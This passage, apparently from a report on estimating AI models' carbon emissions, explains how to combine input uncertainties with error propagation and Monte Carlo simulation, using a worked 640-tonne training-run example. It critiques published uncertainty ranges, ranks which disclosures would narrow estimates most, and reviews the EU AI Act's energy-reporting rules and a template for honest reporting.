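The factor of 6 to 25 doesn't belong in that product. It describes how much energy use varies between requests, so it would remain even if every company used the same method. Dividing T by the number of requests doesn't require the energy of any individual request. If the company divides by accelerator-seconds instead, long requests are assigned more of T and short ones less, but the average over all requests stays the same. The functional unit drops out of the formula for f, because N × c is the total emissions from inference, which the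 operator can meter without counting requests. For the average request, the remaining factors give 5 × 2, a tenfold difference.

The functional unit does matter to a report about one particular request. In Garland and Heneghan's model, the median request uses 37% of the mean energy. If a company assigned training emissions in proportion to energy, the median request would receive 37% of its share under an equal split, a 2.7-fold difference. Combined with the tenfold difference, that makes a 27-fold difference. A 250-fold difference would require one company to describe a short request and another a very long one, so a reader would be comparing two different requests.

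Estimates for a new model can still differ by a factor of 100, because the number of requests per day is also uncertain. Bashir and colleagues mention that usage varies by orders of magnitude but leave it out of their multiplication. If one analyst expects 10 million requests a day and another expects 100 million, the existing tenfold gap becomes a hundredfold one. For a closed model, the gap narrows as requests come in, and once the model is retired, the developer's logs settle how long it was in service and how many requests it handled. The fivefold difference over the boundary remains, because analysts can still disagree about whether to count the failed runs, even if the logs record how much computing those runs used.

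## Combining the uncertainties into one range

Every input to a carbon estimate has its own uncertainty, but readers usually want a single range for the result. The UN climate convention's *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (UNFCCC, 2025), training material for people who compile national emissions totals, presents two ways to calculate that range. Error propagation uses a short formula, while Monte Carlo simulation repeats the whole calculation thousands of times with randomly varied inputs. Both methods work for machine-learning models, but only for uncertainty about facts.

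### Errors in a product

Suppose two inputs are each equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, and the error in one has no connection with the error in the other. A quarter of the time both are too high, and their product is 21% too high (1.1 × 1.1). A quarter of the time both are too low, and the product is 19% too low. In the remaining half the errors nearly cancel and leave the product 1% too low. The typical error in the product is therefore more than 10% but less than 20%. Error propagation estimates it by adding the squares of the relative errors and taking the square root:

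```
relative error of a product = √(error₁² + error₂² + error₃² + ...)
```

For the two inputs this gives √(10² + 10²), or 14%.

The IPCC's 2006 guidelines apply this rule to 95% ranges, which should contain the true value 95 times out of 100. If the ten-hour job has an error of 5% in accelerator energy, 10% in the server allowance and 10% in carbon intensity, the combined error is √(5² + 10² + 10²), or 15%. The 2.8 kg of operational emissions then becomes a range of 2.4 to 3.2 kg. Simply adding the errors would give 25%.

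Embodied emissions are added to operational emissions, so the two errors have to be squared and summed in kilograms instead of percentages. The operational error is 0.42 kg. Even if the 0.13 kg of embodied emissions could be off by 100%, the error of the total is √(0.42² + 0.13²), or 0.44 kg, which is still 15% of the total.

The rule applies to errors that could go in either direction. If an estimator knows that a method gives low estimates, the IPCC advises correcting the central figure before calculating the range. For CodeCarbon on Fischer's workstation, that means scaling up the estimates instead of attaching a range of ±30% to them.

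### When the errors are large

Error propagation is an approximation that, according to the IPCC, is reasonably accurate while the standard deviation is below about 30% of the average, which corresponds to a 95% range of about ±60%. Outsiders' estimates often have larger errors. For example, if the estimate for training a model is 100 tonnes ±120%, the range runs from −20 to 220 tonnes. The negative values are impossible because training a model can't remove carbon dioxide from the air.

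The lower end falls below zero, which is impossible, because a "plus or minus" range extends equally far in both directions. Even at ±100%, a bell curve gives about a 2% chance of negative emissions. The formula also makes the range too narrow when the combined error of multiplied quantities is large. The IPCC's correction widens the range by 6% when the calculated error is 100%, and by 69% when it is 230%.

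Ratios avoid the problem with negative values. An uncertainty factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate, and neither end can fall below zero. To combine factors, an estimator takes their logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. The squares then add as before:

```
ln(k)² = ln(k₁)² + ln(k₂)² + ln(k₃)² + ...
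```

Here k is the combined factor, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the factors of the inputs. Two inputs with a factor of 2 each give a combined factor of 2.7, whereas multiplying them would give 4. The two formulas give nearly the same result for small errors, since the logarithm of 1.05 is 0.049, almost the same as 5%.

Logarithms also make sense statistically, because multiplying many uncertain quantities tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The distribution has a long tail of high values and never reaches zero.

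### A training run of 640 tonnes

This illustrative example counts only the electricity used in the final training run. An outsider estimates that the accelerators used 1,000 MWh. The overhead, which is the server allowance multiplied by the PUE, is 1.6, and the grid's carbon intensity is 0.4 tonnes per MWh. The estimated emissions are 1,000 × 1.6 × 0.4, or 640 tonnes.

| Input | Estimate | Factor | Probable range | ln(factor) | Squared |
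|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator energy | 1,000 MWh | 1.5 | 667–1,500 MWh | 0.405 | 0.164 |
| Overhead | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.28–2.0 | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.4 t/MWh | 1.3 | 0.31–0.52 t/MWh | 0.262 | 0.069 |
| Emissions | 640 t | 1.70 | 376–1,089 t | 0.532 | 0.283 |

The last row comes from adding up the squares in the final column, which total 0.283. The square root of that is 0.532, the natural logarithm of 1.70. Dividing and multiplying 640 by 1.70 gives a range of about 380 to 1,090 tonnes.

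The factors are assumptions. For example, a factor of 1.3 for carbon intensity is reasonable if the estimator knows roughly which American grid the job used. An estimator who knew only the country would need a larger factor, because the regional grids differ so much.

A more cautious estimator might multiply the three worst-case factors, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.3, to get 2.44, which gives a range of 263 to 1,560 tonnes. The true figure would usually reach the top of that range only if all three inputs were high at once. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the chance that it exceeds 1,560 tonnes is only about one in 2,000. The worst-case range is useful as an outer limit, but its ends are far less likely to be reached than the ends of each input's range.

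### Monte Carlo simulation

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the estimator first gives each input a probability distribution. For the training run, accelerator energy could have a lognormal distribution with its middle at 1,000 MWh and a 2.5% chance of exceeding 1,500 MWh. The computer draws one random value for each input, multiplies them and stores the result. The first few draws might look like this:

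| Draw | Accelerator energy | Overhead | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 MWh | 1.50 | 0.38 t/MWh | 684 t |
| 2 | 860 MWh | 1.71 | 0.41 t/MWh | 603 t |
| 3 | 1,480 MWh | 1.63 | 0.45 t/MWh | 1,086 t |

After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the results and discards the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The remaining results span the 95% range. The IPCC suggests continuing until the estimated range is stable to within 1%. More draws make the range more stable but not narrower, because the uncertainty comes from the distributions the estimator chose.

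With lognormal inputs, the simulation gives the same range as the formula, 376 to 1,089 tonnes. Its average is about 664 tonnes, slightly above the middle value of 640, because the high results lie further from the middle than the low ones. The difference matters when adding up emissions from many models, because only the averages can be summed.

The simulation is more useful when an input doesn't fit a simple curve. Suppose the developer has two data centres, one on a grid at 0.12 tonnes per MWh and the other at 0.5, and hasn't said which one trained the model. The run emitted about 192 tonnes if it was at the first site, or 800 if it was at the second. If the two are equally likely, and the energy and overhead are as uncertain as before, the 95% range is about 130 to 1,180 tonnes. But only one draw in 40 falls between 305 and 504 tonnes. An estimate of 500 tonnes, close to the average,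 would describe neither possibility well, and a bell curve around it would hide the gap.

In less extreme cases, the two methods usually agree. In the United Kingdom's emissions inventory for 2003, error propagation gave ±17%, and a simulation gave −6% to +17%. For Finland, the results were ±16% and −14% to +15%. Error propagation can't produce a lopsided range, but it needs only a spreadsheet.

### Errors that move together

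The calculation for the 640 tonnes assumes that the three errors are independent, but they may not be. A server's fans and power supplies use a fairly constant number of watts, so if the chips drew less power than the estimator thought, the true overhead multiplier would be higher and the two errors would partly cancel. However, an old, badly run data centre may have both inefficient chips and inefficient cooling, in which case an estimator who assumed a modern site would have set both inputs too low.

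The link between two errors can be added to the formula through their correlation, r, which runs from −1 (always opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together):

```
ln(k)² = ln(k₁)² + ln(k₂)² + 2 × r × ln(k₁) × ln(k₂)
```

The IPCC suggests calculating one case with independent errors and another with fully correlated ones, to see how much the answer depends on the assumption. For the training run the results are:

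| Relationship between the errors | Combined factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and overhead always opposite | 1.38 | 465–881 t |
| All three independent | 1.70 | 376–1,089 t |
| Energy and overhead always together | 1.98 | 324–1,265 t |
| All three always together | 2.44 | 263–1,560 t |

The last row is the same as the product of the three worst cases, so multiplying worst cases amounts to assuming perfect correlation.

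Correlated errors matter less in comparisons. Suppose the same developer trained a second model in the same data centre, and it used twice as much electricity. Its estimated emissions are 1,280 tonnes, with a range of 752 to 2,179. The two models' ranges overlap, but an error in the overhead or the carbon intensity would affect both models equally and leave their ratio unchanged. Only the errors in the two energy figures affect the ratio, so the second model emitted between 1.1 and 3.6 times as much as the first. If all the errors had been independent, the range would have been 0.9 to 4.2 times, and the ranking would have been in doubt.

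### The range around Hugging Carbon's total

The effect of correlation is much larger when an estimator adds up thousands of models. Wang and colleagues put the training emissions of 5,227 open models at 60,000 tonnes, ±24,000. They began with typical errors for the inputs:

| Input | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Training FLOPs, Tiers 1 and 2 | 5–15% |
| Training FLOPs, guessed from parameters in Tier 3 | 60–80% |
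| Average chip power | 5–10% |
| Utilisation | 10–25% |
| Extra running time, for example for communication | 10–20% |
| Carbon intensity | 10–20% |

They then gave each tier a range, which they describe as following from these errors and the squared-error formula. Repeating the calculation gives narrower ranges. For Tier 2 the largest values in the table produce √(15² + 10² + 25² + 20² + 20²), or 42%. For Tier 3 they produce 89%. The stated ranges begin at about that point:

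| Tier | Squared errors, smallest to largest | Plain addition of the errors | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19–42% | 40–90% | 40–70% |
| 3 | 63–89% | 95–155% | 90–150% |

The stated ranges are closer to what plain addition would give. The table of errors omits PUE, which is in the formula, but even a 20% error in PUE would raise the largest results only to 46% and 91%.

The wider ranges may still be nearer the truth. In the masking test, which hid data that developers had disclosed, the median Tier 2 error was 57%, so the table probably understates some input errors. For example, 10–20% for carbon intensity looks small when so few developers name the training region. Wang and colleagues also don't attach a probability to their "typical" errors, so a reader can't tell whether a tier's range should contain 95% of its models or only half.

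The ±120% range for Tier 3 has the same flaw as the 100-tonne example, since a model estimated at 10 tonnes would emit between −2 and 22 tonnes. Treating the largest errors in the table as factors (1.8 for FLOPs, 1.25 for utilisation and so on) gives a combined factor of about 2.0, or a range of 5 to 20 tonnes.

To get an error for the total, they took one representative error for each tier and weighted it by the tier's share of emissions:

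| Tier | Share of emissions | Emissions | Error | Error in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 19,800 t | 10% | 1,980 t |
| 2 | 60% | 36,000 t | 55% | 19,800 t |
| 3 | 7% | 4,200 t | 120% | 5,040 t |
| All | 100% | 60,000 t | 45% | 26,820 t |

They rounded the 45% to 40%, which is where the 24,000 tonnes comes from. Without the rounding it would be about 27,000.

Averaging the errors this way assumes that every model's estimate is wrong in the same direction. If one Tier 2 estimate is 55% too low, so are all the others, and the Tier 1 and Tier 3 estimates are also too low. If the three tiers' errors were independent of each other, the combined error would be the square root of the sum of their squares, about 20,500 tonnes or 34% of the total.

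If each model's error were independent, overestimates and underestimates would mostly cancel. For models with equal emissions, the relative error of their combined emissions would fall with the square root of the number of models. Emissions are concentrated in a few large models (Llama 3.1 405B alone accounts for about a seventh of the total), so suppose Tier 2 consisted of just 50 models with equal emissions. Their combined error would be 55% ÷ √50, or 8%. This is 2,800 tonnes, about 5% of the total for all tiers.

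In practice, some errors are independent and others are shared across models. An error in one model's token count is probably unrelated to the error in another's. But Wang and colleagues assumed a PUE of 1.2 for their calculations. If the true average were 1.4, every estimate that uses this value would be 14% too low, and adding more models wouldn't reduce the error. They also treated GPUs of unknown type as A100s drawing 400 watts and applied one fitted formula to all of Tier 2.

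If the errors in power, utilisation and running time are fully shared in Tier 2 and the other errors cancel completely, the largest values in the table give a shared error of √(10² + 25² + 20²), or 34%. Tier 2 then contributes about 12,000 tonnes of uncertainty, a fifth of the total for all tiers. So ±24,000 tonnes is wide compared with the table of errors, but the masking test results make it look reasonable.

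Wang and colleagues also ran a Monte Carlo simulation to find the main sources of uncertainty. They varied FLOPs by 30%, hardware efficiency and related overheads by 20%, and carbon intensity by 10%, with 1,000 draws each. FLOPs accounted for 66% of the variance (the squared spread), hardware for 27% and the grid for 7%. These results mostly reflect the assumed variations, since the squares of 30, 20 and 10 are in the proportions 64%, 29% and 7%. If the simulation used the largest Tier 2 errors from their table instead, FLOPs would account for only 13%.

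### A probabilistic model for large AI models

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Uncertainty in Embodied and Operational Carbon of Large AI Models*, built probability distributions into the estimate from the start. Their Probabilistic Carbon Accounting Model (PCAM) covers embodied and operational emissions, with separate sub-models for processors, memory and storage. They collected data on the sub-models' parameters from various sources, turned the data into distributions, and used these to quantify the uncertainty of the footprint. Chen and colleagues had done something similar for chip manufacture alone.

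In their comparison, PCAM's error was at most 7.44%, while that of *LLMCarbon*, which returns a single figure, reached 108.51%, an estimate about 2.1 times the reference figure. In *LLMCarbon*'s own tests, however, its predictions were within 8.2% of published values for operational emissions from training, and within 3.3% for inference with GPT-3. A tool's measured accuracy evidently depends on the test cases, so PCAM's 7.44% may also change with other models.

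These percentages measure how close the estimates came to reference figures, not how wide PCAM's ranges are or whether those widths are right. Testing the widths would require counting, across many models, how often the true value fell inside the range. A 95% range that contains the true value only 60% of the time is too narrow, even if its centre is accurate. Few developers publish measured emissions, so this test would be hard to run on large models.

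A probabilistic model can also make an estimate look less certain than a simpler model would. The IPCC notes that switching to a more detailed method sometimes widens the calculated range, often because it reveals uncertainty the simpler method left out. A tool that returns one number for a chip or a training run has the same gaps in its data, but its users can't see them.

### Why choices of method stay out of the simulation

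In the example with two data centres, each site had a probability of 50%, although only one of them trained the model and the developer could say which. Chen and colleagues likewise weighted countries by their share of chip production, although each chip came from one particular factory. Probabilities suit missing facts like these because they describe how likely each answer is to be true.

The choice between location-based and market-based accounting is different because the two methods answer different questions, and both answers are correct. Suppose the developer of the 640-tonne model bought clean-energy certificates for three-quarters of its electricity, which lowers the market-based carbon intensity to 0.1 tonnes per MWh. The location-based figure is 640 tonnes and the market-based figure is 160. A simulation that picked each method half the time would report an average of 400 tonnes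 and a range of roughly 100 to 1,000. Neither method gives 400 tonnes, and no data-centre record could justify giving each method a 50% chance of being true.

Mixing the methods also makes the range harder to use. A reader who sees 100 to 1,000 tonnes may expect better meters to narrow it, when most of the width comes from the choice of accounting method. The weights are also arbitrary. Giving the market-based method a weight of 90% produces an average near 200 tonnes, and giving it 10% produces nearly 600. The same problem arises with the choice between counting only the final run and counting the whole project.

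There is still a reasonable case for including choices in the range. Readers often take a published range to cover everything that might be wrong, so a range of 380 to 1,090 tonnes looks too narrow if a different system boundary would multiply the total by five. According to the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, such structural questions typically lie outside statistics. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed probabilistic methods for them, such as asking experts to weight alternative models.

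Weighting makes sense when the alternatives are different ways of estimating the same quantity. For example, two data companies may use different grid simulations to estimate the marginal carbon intensity for the same hour. One estimate may be more accurate, and an expert who trusts it more can give it a higher weight. The average and marginal intensity of that hour are different quantities, so an expert's confidence in one can't be used to weight it against the other. Calculating a separate range for each method is a better way to address the worry about narrow ranges, because it shows the reader how much of the difference comes from the choice of method.

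A choice of method can also be treated as an uncertain fact when someone else will make it. The GHG Protocol, for example, has not yet settled the dispute over hourly matching. A company forecasting the emissions figure it will have to publish in 2029 could reasonably put a 30% chance on the strict rule and take a weighted average of the results under the two rules. That average would be useful for planning a budget, but the company would still have to calculate the model's emissions separately under each rule.

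## Which measurements would narrow the range most

A measurement helps most when it replaces the widest guess, which is not always the quantity that instruments measure best. In the example of the 640-tonne training run, the combined factor of 1.70 came from three uncertain inputs, with factors of 1.5 for accelerator energy, 1.25 for overhead and 1.3 for carbon intensity. Suppose the developer publishes one of these accurately enough to cut its factor to 1.05, and the figure matches the estimate:

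| Input the developer publishes | Combined factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 376–1,089 t |
| Overhead | 1.62 | 394–1,040 t |
| Carbon intensity | 1.59 | 402–1,019 t |
| Accelerator energy | 1.42 | 452–906 t |
| All three | 1.09 | 588–696 t |

Accelerator energy has the largest effect on the range because the squared logarithms of the inputs' spreads add up, which gives the widest spread extra weight. Energy contributes 0.164 of the total of 0.283, a variance share of 58%. Carbon intensity contributes 24% and overhead 18%.

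A much better energy meter could cut the energy factor from 1.05 to 1.01, but that would lower the combined factor only from 1.42 to 1.41, so the next effort should go into the carbon intensity. Publishing the carbon intensity narrows the range by 13% on its own, and narrows the remaining range by a third once the energy is known.

Where the meter is placed also matters. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), which compares levels of measurement within data centres, recommends metering whole servers. In the example, a server meter would replace the estimates of both the accelerator energy and the overhead inside the server. If the PUE still contributed a factor of 1.1, the combined factor would be 1.33, compared with 1.42 for a chip meter.

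The ranking also depends on the question. When comparing the emissions of two models from the same data centre, measuring carbon intensity does not help because it affects both equally. Measuring both models' accelerator energy to within a factor of 1.05 would narrow the range for the ratio of their emissions from the earlier 1.1–3.6 to 1.9–2.1.

With all three inputs measured, the estimate still ranges from 588 to 696 tonnes. That range is much narrower than the gap between accounting methods, since the same run came to 160 tonnes under market-based accounting. *Beyond Counting Carbon* (Cook, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) reworked a published case study to follow principles that most assessment frameworks share, and the result changed a lot, which better metering could not have prevented.

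### When the region is unknown

The factor of 1.3 for carbon intensity assumes that the estimator knows roughly which American grid the job used, but most estimators know less. Regional averages in the United States run from about 0.12 to 0.5 tonnes per MWh, or roughly 0.25 with a factor of 2 either way. For a model that could have been trained anywhere, a guess of 0.2 with a factor of 4 either way covers grids from those like France's to those that run mostly on coal.

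| What the estimator knows about the location | Combined factor | Range | Variance share of energy | Variance share of carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly which US grid | 1.70 | 376–1,089 t | 58% | 24% |
| Only that it was in the US | 2.30 | 174–920 t | 24% | 69% |
| Nothing | 4.31 | 74–1,380 t | 8% | 90% |

In the last row, a perfect record of accelerator energy would barely help, because reducing the energy factor to 1.05 lowers the combined factor only to 4.08. Publishing the name of the grid would lower it to 1.70 and cost nothing.

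Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the models on Hugging Face, with most of the variance coming from FLOPs and only 7% from the grid. But those shares mostly reflect the errors they assumed, which were 30% for FLOPs, 20% for hardware and 10% for the grid. With a factor of 2 for the grid and the other two errors unchanged, the grid's share would be 82%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty comes mainly from missing metadata. That may well be right, but their simulation can't show it, or which missing fact matters most.

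An error of 10% is reasonable for a model whose region is public, but few developers name the region. Only five of the models have a reported carbon intensity. For the rest, Wang and colleagues inferred the region from the developer's computing facilities or affiliation, and used a world average of 445 g per kWh when they couldn't infer it.

A better ranking would come from hiding one fact at a time about well-documented models and seeing how far the estimates move. Wang and colleagues did this for FLOPs in their masking test, but they left the carbon intensity visible throughout, so the test doesn't show how much knowing the region would help. Their fitted formula gives some evidence about chip type. For the same FLOPs and grid, models trained on the H100 family emitted 56% less than those trained on the A100 family, so naming the chip can resolve a 2.3-fold difference in the estimate.

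### What an outside analyst needs

An analyst who wants the emissions of a whole project has one more unknown, because the four projects with published figures used between 1.5 and 25 times as much as their final runs. A guess of 6 with a factor of 4 covers that spread. If the developer has published nothing, the combined factor is then 7.5:

| What the developer publishes | Combined factor |
|---|---|
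| Nothing | 7.5 |
| Accelerator energy of the final run | 7.2 |
| Region | 4.4 |
| Region and hours | 4.3 |
| Accelerator-hours over the whole project | 4.3 |
| Region, hours and whole-project accelerator-hours | 1.6 |
| All of these and the accelerator energy | 1.3 |

These factors are rough assumptions, but moderate changes to them wouldn't change the order. The analyst should ask for the region and the accelerator-hours before the metered energy, although people usually ask for the energy. Exactly when the job ran hardly matters until almost everything else is known.

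The idle share ranks lower for a training run, where it is one part of the overhead. If the developer hasn't published the energy or the accelerator-hours, token counts help because the analyst can use them to calculate the FLOPs. Token counts matter much more for estimating the emissions from a single answer. Supplier data on chips usually ranks last, because making the hardware caused only 4% of Olmo 3's emissions.

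### What a cloud customer needs

A customer who rents accelerators already knows the region, chips and hours, which are the analyst's largest unknowns. The energy and overhead remain uncertain by a combined factor of about 1.6 if the customer starts from the chips' rated power. Logging the chips' power with free software reduces this to about 1.3. The remaining uncertainty comes from the server allowance, the PUE and the share of idle machines, which only the provider can supply.

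Bashir and colleagues, who work at Amazon, say that customers can already get the data for a basic estimate of a final training run from the carbon dashboards of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This takes little work, but the customer has to accept the provider's way of dividing shared electricity. A customer who also logs chip power can at least check that the provider's figure isn't lower than what the chips consumed.

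A company that uses someone else's model needs different measurements. Its invoices list token counts, which Sustainable AI Group describes as easy to track. These counts distinguish an office that uses chat from one that runs coding agents all day. The company also needs the energy used per token, which only the model's operator can measure.

### What a developer should record

A developer that owns its servers can measure everything except the emissions from manufacturing its chips, but some measurements narrow the range much more than others. Suppose the final run emitted 640 tonnes, measured to within 5%, and the developer guesses that all other runs emitted 2,560 tonnes, give or take 50%. The total is 3,200 tonnes with an error of 1,280 tonnes, almost all of it from the other runs, so a better meter on the final run would barely reduce it. Adding up the other runs' accelerator-hours,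 so that their emissions are known to within 10%, would cut the error to about 260 tonnes.

Bashir and colleagues suggest taking the accelerator-hours from experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, which record each training run. They put the ratio of the whole project to the final run at 2 to 3 for well-understood designs. The ratio for Olmo 3, a fairly ordinary language model, was 5.6, so a developer should calculate the ratio from its own logs if it has them.

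For a model in service, the most valuable measurement can be the share of energy used while GPUs are idle. The studies of idling GPUs found shares between 6% and 65%, so total energy was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the energy spent on computing. Supplier data on chips matters more when the grid is clean. If BLOOM had trained in Sweden, making the hardware would have caused two-thirds of its emissions, and a factor-of-two error in the hardware estimate would have outweighed any error in the electricity estimate.

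### Cost and confidentiality

Most of these measurements are cheap, and companies' objections are mainly about what rivals could learn from them:

| Measurement | Cost | What a rival could learn | A less revealing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region and hours | A line of text, and a job log for the hours | Where the company trains its models | A band of carbon intensity |
| Whole-project accelerator-hours | Adding up logs, if the team kept them | The research budget | The ratio to the final run |
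| Metered energy | Free software for chips, sensors or meters for servers | Roughly how many FLOPs the training took | One total for a family of models |
| Idle share | Constant monitoring of the cluster | How well the company fills its machines | A yearly average |
| Token counts | Almost nothing, since billing needs them | Usage and revenue | The average per request |
| Supplier data on chips | Collecting data from factories and their suppliers | Factory yields | One total per chip |

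Less revealing disclosures would still provide most of the benefit. If a developer says only that the grid's carbon intensity was between 300 and 400 g per kWh, the combined factor for the model with no known location falls from 4.3 to 1.6 without revealing the data center's address. NVIDIA has published totals for its boards without publishing yields. Token totals are harder to disclose in a less revealing form, because estimating training emissions per request requires the total, not the average. A developer could release the total after retiring the model, when it is less useful to competitors.

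Energy is the objection I would expect a developer to press hardest.

At the efficiencies that Wang and colleagues assume, 1,000 MWh of accelerator energy corresponds to about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on H100s or 1.0 × 10²⁴ on A100s. A rival who knew the chip and the energy used could therefore make a reasonable estimate of the training compute. But rivals can already make rough estimates from a model's speed and price, and they could not work out the compute for individual runs from a total for several models.

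Companies also have a reason not to go first, because one that publishes a full count looks worse than one that publishes only its final run or nothing at all. A rule that binds every company would solve this, but voluntary disclosure can't. Research organisations have published whole-project figures for BLOOM, Olmo 3 and Moshi, but they share much of their work anyway. Their example shows that the accounting is feasible, but a commercial company could still lose by doing it.

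### How much developers disclose now

Wang and colleagues counted 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, of which 2,422 have an emissions field and 126 mention energy or emissions in their description, together under 0.2%. That share is somewhat misleading because many repositories are copies or compressed versions that took no training. After duplicates are removed, 5.6% of the 5,227 popular models have a usable emissions figure, including Meta's Llama 3 and some versions of Llama 4.

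The leading closed developers publish less. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither their greenhouse-gas emissions nor sustainability reports, according to ServerNews' *Конец ESG-эпохи?* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg story from August. Even ExxonMobil has voluntarily produced sustainability reports for years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026). Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt covers inference but not training.

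California now requires large companies, including AI firms, to report their emissions. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) adds that a recent ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, could make AI's full footprint harder to track. A company's total gives an upper limit on the emissions of any one of its models, but that limit is reliable only if the report includes servers the company rents from others.

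### What the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and to national authorities. It must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption", and a provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing used. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left this wording in place.

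The public has no right to see the figure, which authorities must keep confidential. The list of information for companies that build on a model doesn't include energy. Under the EU's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing their documentation. Open-source models are exempt unless the law classes them as posing systemic risk, although open developers disclose the most.

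The code's *Model Documentation Form* has a field for training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. Rounding to two figures causes an error of at most 5%, the same as the factor of 1.05 in the examples. A provider may enter "N/A" if its cloud or hardware supplier withholds critical information, but must name the type of information withheld. For inference, providers report the FLOPs of a test task, not energy. The form has no field for the region, the PUE or carbon emissions, and the energy field doesn't specify whether experiments and failed runs count.

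Regulators who request the form will therefore receive the measurement that helps least when the location is unknown. In that case, even an energy figure covering the whole building would lower the combined factor only from 4.3 to 4.0. The AI Office can ask signatories for additional information it needs for its tasks, and asking for the region would be most useful.

The Act also lets the Commission set binding methods for measuring energy. The standards the Commission requested have not arrived, so the detailed requirements remain undefined (Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, *Energy and resource efficiency*). The Commission consulted developers until 15 May 2026 for a study that will inform the measurement rules and a possible energy label for AI (MLex, *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026). In October the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho,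 closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy use by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

A separate EU scheme will rate data centres on energy efficiency, much like the labels on household appliances. The Commission approved it in September 2026, giving the European Parliament and the Council two months to scrutinise it, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. If the ratings show how much electricity goes to cooling and other building equipment, they will help outsiders estimate that overhead, the input that narrowed the 640-tonne range least.

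## Reporting a wide range honestly

Most developers don't publish the region, the accelerator-hours or the energy behind a model, so many outside estimates will stay wide. A wide estimate can still be useful if readers can see what it includes and what would change it.

### A filled-in report

An outsider could publish the estimate for the 640-tonne training run, whose range came from combining the errors in its three inputs, like this:

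| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much of the grid's emissions belongs to the model's final training run? |
| Counted | Electricity for the accelerators, the rest of the servers, cooling and other building overhead |
| Left out | Making the hardware (probably a few per cent more); answering users' requests |
| Electricity | 1,600 MWh (1,000–2,500) |
| Emissions, local grid | 640 t (380–1,100) |
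| Emissions, counting clean-energy contracts | 160 t (94–270) |
| Emissions, local grid, whole project | 3,800 t (870–17,000) |
| Meaning of the ranges | 95% probability, based on assumed errors in the inputs |
| Largest assumptions | Accelerator energy, which alone could move the 640 t to between 430 and 960 t; carbon intensity, 490 to 830 t |
| Range if the developer published its measurements | About 9% either way |
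| Date | December 2026, using grid data for 2024 |

The contract row uses the earlier assumption that certificates cover three-quarters of the developer's electricity. Google's contracts cut its carbon intensity by about the same proportion in 2024, according to Elsworth and colleagues. The whole-project row multiplies the final run by six, roughly the middle value for the four projects with published totals. Its range is wide because those projects differ so much.

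The question comes first because it determines which carbon intensity to use. The 640 tonnes is the run's share of what the grid emitted. Someone deciding whether to start the run would need a marginal factor instead, which might give a very different number for the same electricity.

The list of exclusions is more useful if it gives an estimated size for each one, as Bashir and colleagues recommend. Readers can't tell from "hardware not included" whether the omission is large or small, but they can ignore it if they know that hardware would add only a few per cent.

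Electricity needs its own row because a carbon figure depends on both a model's efficiency and its location. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MWh training run, which emits about 20 tonnes in Sweden, 350 in Germany and 700 in Poland. The foundation is an industry group whose steering members include Google and Microsoft. A reader who sees only the 20 tonnes can't tell whether the model was efficient. Reporting the megawatt-hours also lets anyone redo the calculation when better grid data appears. Bashir and colleagues recommend reporting both electricity and carbon, but say that no current standard requires it.

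Without a probability, a range could describe a typical error or the worst imaginable one. The 95% follows the IPCC's convention, but here it depends on the estimator's judgement of three errors, not on a record of past mistakes, so the table includes that caveat. The row for published measurements shows how much of the range comes from measurement error. If the developer published good data that confirmed the central figure, the range would still be about 590 to 700 tonnes. The rest of the width comes from missing information.

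Each choice of method gets its own row, because there is no meaningful probability that the local grid, rather than the contracts, gives the true figure. Each row should also list its assumptions. If the developer had bought a fixed 1,200 certificates (one per MWh) instead of covering a fixed share of its use, any electricity beyond 1,200 MWh would count at the grid's full 0.4 tonnes per MWh. The contract row would then run from zero to about 540 tonnes, even if the grid's carbon intensity were known exactly. Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026) has a similar layout, with a separate sensitivity analysis and separate sections on the boundary, the functional unit and allocation.

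Printing 376 to 1,089 tonnes would suggest that the ends of the range are known to the nearest tonne. Wang and colleagues set a sensible rule of at most two significant digits for a total and one for its uncertainty, but they reported an uncertainty of ±24,000 tonnes, which the rule would round to ±20,000. Their unrounded uncertainty was about 27,000 tonnes, which would round to 30,000. Rounding partway through the calculation changed the result, so it is safer to round once, at the end.

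The date of an emission factor matters because these factors change quickly. For the same electricity use, Google's market-based factor for 2023 gives an emissions estimate 44% higher than its factor for 2024.

### Faults in published figures

On 10 June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the figure but noted that it left out a lot. Elsworth and colleagues say it can't be compared with other estimates because Altman gave neither a system boundary nor a method.

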